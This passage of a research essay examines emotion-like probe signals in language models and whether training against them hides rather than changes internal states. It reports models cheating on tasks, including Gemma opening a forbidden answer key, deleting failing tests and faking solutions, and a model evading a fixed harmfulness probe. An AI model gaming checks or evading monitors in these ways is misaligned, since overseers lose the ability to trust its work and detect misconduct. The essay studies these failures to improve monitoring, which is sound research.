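Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues come closest to measuring Peiris's idea. They split the task badness direction in Qwen into an emotional part, which 53 emotion vectors could reproduce, and a remainder at right angles to all of those vectors. The emotional part made up 34% of the direction's squared length. If the model's activity had 5,000 dimensions, 53 random directions would reproduce only about 1% of a typical direction's squared length. Task badness is therefore strongly emotional, but most of it (66%) lies outside the emotion vectors.

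The remainder has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with a direction for impossible tasks. Since 0.57² is about 0.32, impossibility accounts for roughly a third of the remainder, or 21% of task badness. About 45% of task badness is still unidentified. Some of this could be relevant to how the task is going, and some could be unrelated.

These proportions fit Peiris's second hypothesis, but the effects on behaviour fit it less well. If emotions were only a rough proxy for the situation, the remainder should matter more, but subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating much more than subtracting the remainder did. The emotional part was also slightly better at separating runs with cheating from runs without it (AUROC 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the remainder).

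This is evidence, though not decisive, against the simplest version of the second hypothesis. Desperate people in stories usually have few options, so the emotional part probably contains information about the situation. The remainder predicted cheating nearly as well, although the 53 emotion vectors can't detect it directly. Both parts rose together before Qwen cheated, so an emotion monitor would have missed little here by not tracking the remainder, but they might not rise together during a cover-up.

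Task badness and the value axis have near-zero similarity, which is another reason to be cautious about the names. Jiang and colleagues intended their axis to track whether a model's current approach will succeed, so one would expect the two directions to be nearly opposite.

One explanation is that the two signals track different things. Task badness comes from stories in which one fix after another fails, while the value axis comes from the moment a player satisfies a hidden rule. An agent that finds the bug after ten failed fixes has a poor record but good prospects, so it could score high on both. Another is that one or both directions reflect quirks of the text used to build them. Measuring both signals on the same runs would help distinguish these explanations, because directions at right angles can still give correlated readings.

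### Would appraisals make better names?

If an engineer relabelled the "desperate" vector as "low control", a supervisor could check the new label against the facts by asking whether the agent has the permissions it needs and any untried ideas. The supervisor has no similar way to check "desperate".

Appraisals might also explain results that emotion words don't. Anthropic suggests that unpleasant emotions made Mythos Preview more careful partly because such emotions reduce people's sense of agency. A sense of agency is close to the appraisal of control, so Anthropic is using something like an appraisal to explain an emotion vector's effect.

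The usual list of appraisals leaves out much of what Peiris thinks models represent. Having few options resembles low coping potential, but the core appraisals have no obvious equivalent for the chance of being watched or whether an action is reversible. An agent successfully hiding a violation could score well on goal congruence, expectedness and coping potential. A monitor would need at least a signal for compatibility with norms, and probably a separate one for concealment.

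The few situational directions that researchers have tested also affect behavior less than emotion directions do. In Qwen, subtracting a direction for impossible tasks, or one for tasks that were hard but progressing, reduced cheating less than subtracting desperation did. The second left the cheating rate at 77%. Neither direction measured controllability, so these results don't rule out a situational direction that works better.

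A signal named after a feature of the agent's situation may not measure that feature. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an agent's "coping potential" can rise simply because the agent looks away from a threat.

An engineer could test a proposed name by changing one thing at a time. For example, if a coding agent has failed five times because of a bug in a library, the engineer could give it permission to edit that library in half of the runs. Separately, the engineer could make the user's messages sound panicked in half of the runs without changing what the agent can do. If the signal responds to the permission but not to the panic, "controllability" would be an accurate name for it. If it responds mainly to the panic, a supervisor who read it as controllability would be misled about whether the agent was stuck.

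## What happens when a model is trained to change the signal?

Optimising a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor looks for. Suppose a developer finds that a desperation probe usually rises before a coding agent deletes a failing test, and trains the agent until the probe stays low. The reading might fall because the agent no longer gets into that state, or because the state persists along a direction that the probe misses. In the second case, the agent still deletes tests and the developer has lost the warning.

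Losing an internal signal would matter more now than it once would have, because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors, and a monitor that reads internal activity doesn't need the model to write anything down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the limit for models the institute had tested before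 was about six minutes.

### Seven rejections

Jhaveri and colleagues think developers should train on such signals, though carefully. They study functional welfare, which they define as the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. That representation is close to an appraisal of goal congruence. They propose three tests of whether it is worth attributing such a state to a model:

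- Convergence: different measures of the state should move together.
- Prediction: the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
- Identical histories: if training has changed the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

The tests were run on Gemma 3 27B. The usual way to put it in a bad state was to reject its answers with "Still wrong. Think harder." Another model then scored the frustration in Gemma's final reply from 0 to 10. Each conversation had a matched control without the frustrating element.

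| Setting | Rejections | Frustration | Frustration in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A critic who keeps moving the goalposts | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A distressed user in crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The researchers also took readings from emotion probes and a replica of the functional welfare axis, gave Gemma a questionnaire about negative emotions, and checked whether it could still correct errors. All the measures moved towards distress, but at different points. The frustration probe hardly responded to the impossible puzzles, even though Gemma's replies sounded most frustrated there. After a neutral question about a refrigerator, the frustration in its replies almost vanished, but its questionnaire answers stayed negative.

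The desperation probe's reading rose most in the conversation with the distressed user, so it may have been detecting the user's desperation rather than Gemma's. Jhaveri and colleagues call the convergence result partial and suggest that Gemma has several related states rather than one.

The prediction test used 72 new scenarios. In each, Gemma received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had an opportunity to misbehave. It could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with something false, or quit. Gemma misbehaved in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies.

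Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one case Gemma calmly wrote, "I will now use the file-reading tool to access the answer key." The judge's score for how frustrated Gemma sounded in the reply just before each opportunity didn't predict misbehaviour, but the frustration and desperation probes did, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections.

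The probes were modest predictors of misbehaviour. A reading one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise a 49% chance to 56%. As with task badness in Qwen, that is only enough to help a supervisor decide what to check first. The researchers also chose some of the statistical controls during the analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

Jhaveri and colleagues rate the result on prediction as another partial pass. The researchers built the probes from separate descriptions of setbacks, with no examples of misbehaviour, so the probes did generalise. But the new scenarios used the same kind of rejection, and the effect didn't extend to a different task, arithmetic, where Gemma was no worse at repairing errors after being rejected.

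Steering didn't reproduce the effect either. Pushing Gemma towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, and pushing it in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. The pushes were small, so this is only weak evidence that desperation doesn't cause misbehaviour in Gemma. Repeated failure might raise the probe reading and separately make the model more willing to cheat. If so, training the model to lower the reading would stop the reading from predicting cheating without making the model cheat less.

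### Five ways to make Gemma calmer

The researchers next fine-tuned Gemma to see whether they could reduce its frustration. They trained three versions on 6,000 of Gemma's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. For two of these, they added 1,500 "review" episodes in which Gemma finds and fixes a planted error. They trained a fourth version to have a joyful character, and a fifth on about 15,000 documents about a fictional research field where failed attempts are considered a normal early part of long projects.

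A calmer model writes calmer replies, which become part of the text it reads on the next turn, so it could look better just because the earlier conversation was calmer. The identical-histories test rules this out by giving every version exact copies of the original Gemma's seven-rejection conversations to continue. The table shows how each version differed from the original. Changes in the last three columns are in percentage points, and the error-repair figures come from a separate test.

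| Training | Frustration in reply (0 to 10) | Misbehaviour | Extra misbehaviour caused by rejection | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with review | −1.47 | −18.5 | −3.8 (unclear) | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral narration with review | −0.68 | −16.3 | +2.0 (unclear) | about the same |
| Calm narration, no review | −0.77 | −11.7 | +2.6 (unclear) | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| Joyful character | −2.02 | −29.2 | −12.5 | −5.2 |
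| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −39.1 | −18.7 | −22.7 |

All five versions also had lower frustration and desperation readings, so they passed the test. But passing doesn't show that lower frustration caused the improvement in their behaviour. The three narration versions misbehaved less after neutral conversations too, by about as much as after rejections. Working through thousands of correct solutions may have made Gemma keep at a problem instead of looking for the answer key, whatever its state.

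Only the joyful character and the documents about failure clearly reduced the extra misbehaviour that rejection causes, and both made Gemma worse at correcting errors. With the joyful character, Gemma caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. With the documents about failure, it repaired far fewer wrong steps and flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing repair, compared with 10% for the original model.

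The joyful model overlooked mistakes, much as Qwen did when strong steering stopped it from recognising failed tests. The model trained on documents had trouble telling right from wrong, mistaking each for the other. Neither failure would be worth accepting in the coding agent, whose job depends on noticing that a test has failed.

Training on calm narration with review had the best overall results. It lowered frustration and misbehaviour and slightly improved error correction. The tone itself made no significant difference to frustration, and the review episodes seem to have protected error correction. But much of the internal state remained. Rejection had raised the original model's frustration and desperation readings by 1.21 and 1.42 standard deviations, and this training lowered them by only 0.42 and 0.25.

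These comparisons are preliminary because the researchers trained the three narration versions several times but the other two only once, and all the results come from one model. Jhaveri and colleagues note that Gemma is a weak case for hidden states, because Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence on its choices.

### Suppressed or only hidden?

Jhaveri and colleagues give two reasons for training functional welfare directly. First, a single state can raise the risk of several kinds of misbehaviour, so changing that state might reduce them all. Second, ordinary safety training may fail when a model is in an extreme state. They cite the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which desperation raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%.

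Anthropic draws a more cautious lesson from the same experiments, warning that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. This would be a learned form of deception, and the model might then hide other things too. Anthropic would rather have models show such states openly. It suggests influencing those states earlier, by including more examples of resilience and composure in the text models first learn from.

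Jhaveri and colleagues also worry about masking, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They want to change these states rather than train them away entirely, partly because training them away might remove only their expression. But a developer who selects calm replies as training data is selecting for expression, whatever the intention, and has to check afterwards whether the state itself changed.

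In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that Gemma responded to repeated rejection with apologies, despair and sometimes rows of sad-face emojis. They then used preference training on 280 pairs of replies to impossible number puzzles, with one calm and one frustrated reply in each pair. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%, without any loss on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

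This is the kind of training Anthropic warns about, because it rewarded the model for how its replies sounded. The measure of calm was also imperfect, since the judge gave a frustration score of 0 to a reply that includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

Two checks suggest that the training did more than change Gemma's wording. Training only layers 30 to 35, near the middle of the network, worked nearly as well as training all the layers, while training only the last 20 didn't work. If the training had affected only the wording, adjusting the last layers should have been enough.

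The researchers also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words while each model processed the same frustrated conversation. In the original Gemma, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above its usual level by the end of the first turn. In the trained version, neither anger nor sadness ever rose more than 0.2 standard deviations above its usual level.

In this case, the masking that Anthropic fears doesn't seem to have happened, but Soligo and colleagues point out that a hidden emotion would be hard to detect reliably, because the internal measure can only be checked against the emotion in the text. They also think Gemma may be too incoherent under stress to manage its expression strategically, which a more capable model might do. The training was also better at preventing spirals of frustration than at stopping them once they had started. When the researchers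 started the trained model partway through a breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

Neither team trained directly on an internal reading, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did, using probes for harmfulness and dishonesty instead of emotions. With a fixed probe, the model learned to satisfy it completely while still complying with harmful requests. The model became safer and more honest when the probes were refitted throughout training. In both cases, a new probe fitted from scratch could still detect harmfulness.

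This is encouraging, because it suggests that a model can learn to evade one probe without hiding the information from every probe. It also means developers should never trust the probe they trained against. But refitting a probe is harder for a state like desperation than for harmfulness, because researchers can label a request as harmful by reading it but can't look up whether a model was desperate.

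### The developer shapes both the state and the measure

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that anyone can measure AI welfare. They target the claim that a model's life can go well or badly in a morally important way, but their argument also casts doubt on less ambitious measurements. A vet can choose how to assess an animal's pain but can't redesign its nervous system to improve the score. An AI developer can choose which of a model's internal states, self-reports and behaviour to count, and can also change all three through ordinary training.

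On this view, agreement among measures is poor evidence, because one round of training can change them all together. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on about 600 questions and answers asserting that it was conscious. Twenty other preferences that the training never mentioned also changed, including the model's attitudes to being shut down and having its thoughts read. A person, by contrast, can learn to answer a questionnaire differently but can't also change their hormones and brain activity to match.

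They also argue that people may never notice when a welfare measure is wrong, because nothing in the world exposes the error. By contrast, when Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, the victims sued and the agency had to change it.

Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare is a concept worth using only if it explains behaviour. They need to show that Gemma's state helps to predict what it does, not that Gemma suffers, and we can observe whether it opens a forbidden answer key. If training removes the frustrated language and leaves everything else unchanged, there was never much of a state behind that language. If the language, the internal readings and the behaviour all change together, training has changed the state, and the measures correctly reflect that.

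Xiao and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say harmful behaviour shows only the consequences of a design choice, because developers could retrain the same system not to enter the state, or to enter it without acting on it. This has some force as an objection to moral claims about AI. But someone who only wants to forecast cheating can accept it, since a forecast is useful even if the developer's choices caused the cheating.

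But the objection does show that, if retraining can separate the state from the behaviour, a probe that predicted misbehaviour before training may not predict it afterwards. Even preference training on a meaningless word shifted what scored high on the value axis. Of the three tests, prediction is therefore the one developers most need to repeat after every round of training, although convergence is the easiest to satisfy by accident.

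### Watch it, train on it, or some of each

The simplest policy is to read the signals and never train on them, which best preserves their value as a warning. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that developers should also test models after a run of successes or failures, because testing only fresh copies covers just one state. Developers can also respond to a bad reading by changing the agent's situation, for instance by pausing the task or asking a person for help. Asking Gemma one unrelated question removed the frustration from its replies, but this didn't reset its questionnaire answers and may not reduce cheating.

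A developer who reads the signal without training on it knowingly leaves in place a state that may make the agent misbehave. This approach is also hard to stick to, because choosing which version to release by its reading also selects for a low signal. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of the coding agent, all equally likely to cheat, whose desperation readings differ only by chance. The lowest reading will typically be nearly two standard deviations below the average. Releasing that version would look like progress, even though it is as likely to cheat as the others.

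Developers could also train on some signals and hold out others as a check. For example, they could train on the tone of the agent's replies and check the result with probes, as Soligo and colleagues did. A stronger check would use newly fitted probes and tempting situations that were not used in training. The held-out signals become less useful if developers keep adjusting the training until those signals look good too. The checks also need to cover abilities that training might damage. Without the tests of error correction, the documents about failure would have looked like the best of the five methods, because they reduced misbehaviour the most.

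Jhaveri and colleagues recommend keeping a model's contentment within a range instead of making it as high as possible. They expect very low states to encourage cheating and giving up, and very high ones to encourage flattery and too much compliance. Like a homeostatic reward, a range removes the incentive to keep pushing a reading higher or lower. But the agent could still learn to control the reading instead of the situation, and the right reading depends on the task.

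Jhaveri and colleagues say that training must not damage a model's ability to represent accurately how well it is doing, but they want the behaviour that goes with the state to stay within a benign range.

That suggests it would be better to train the coding agent's behavior than the reading. The developer could leave the agent's estimate of its prospects alone and reward it for honestly reporting an impossible task when those prospects are bad. If this worked, a rise in desperation would no longer predict that the agent would delete a test, because the agent would have stopped cheating. The developer could confirm this by giving it more contradictory tests and checking the files.
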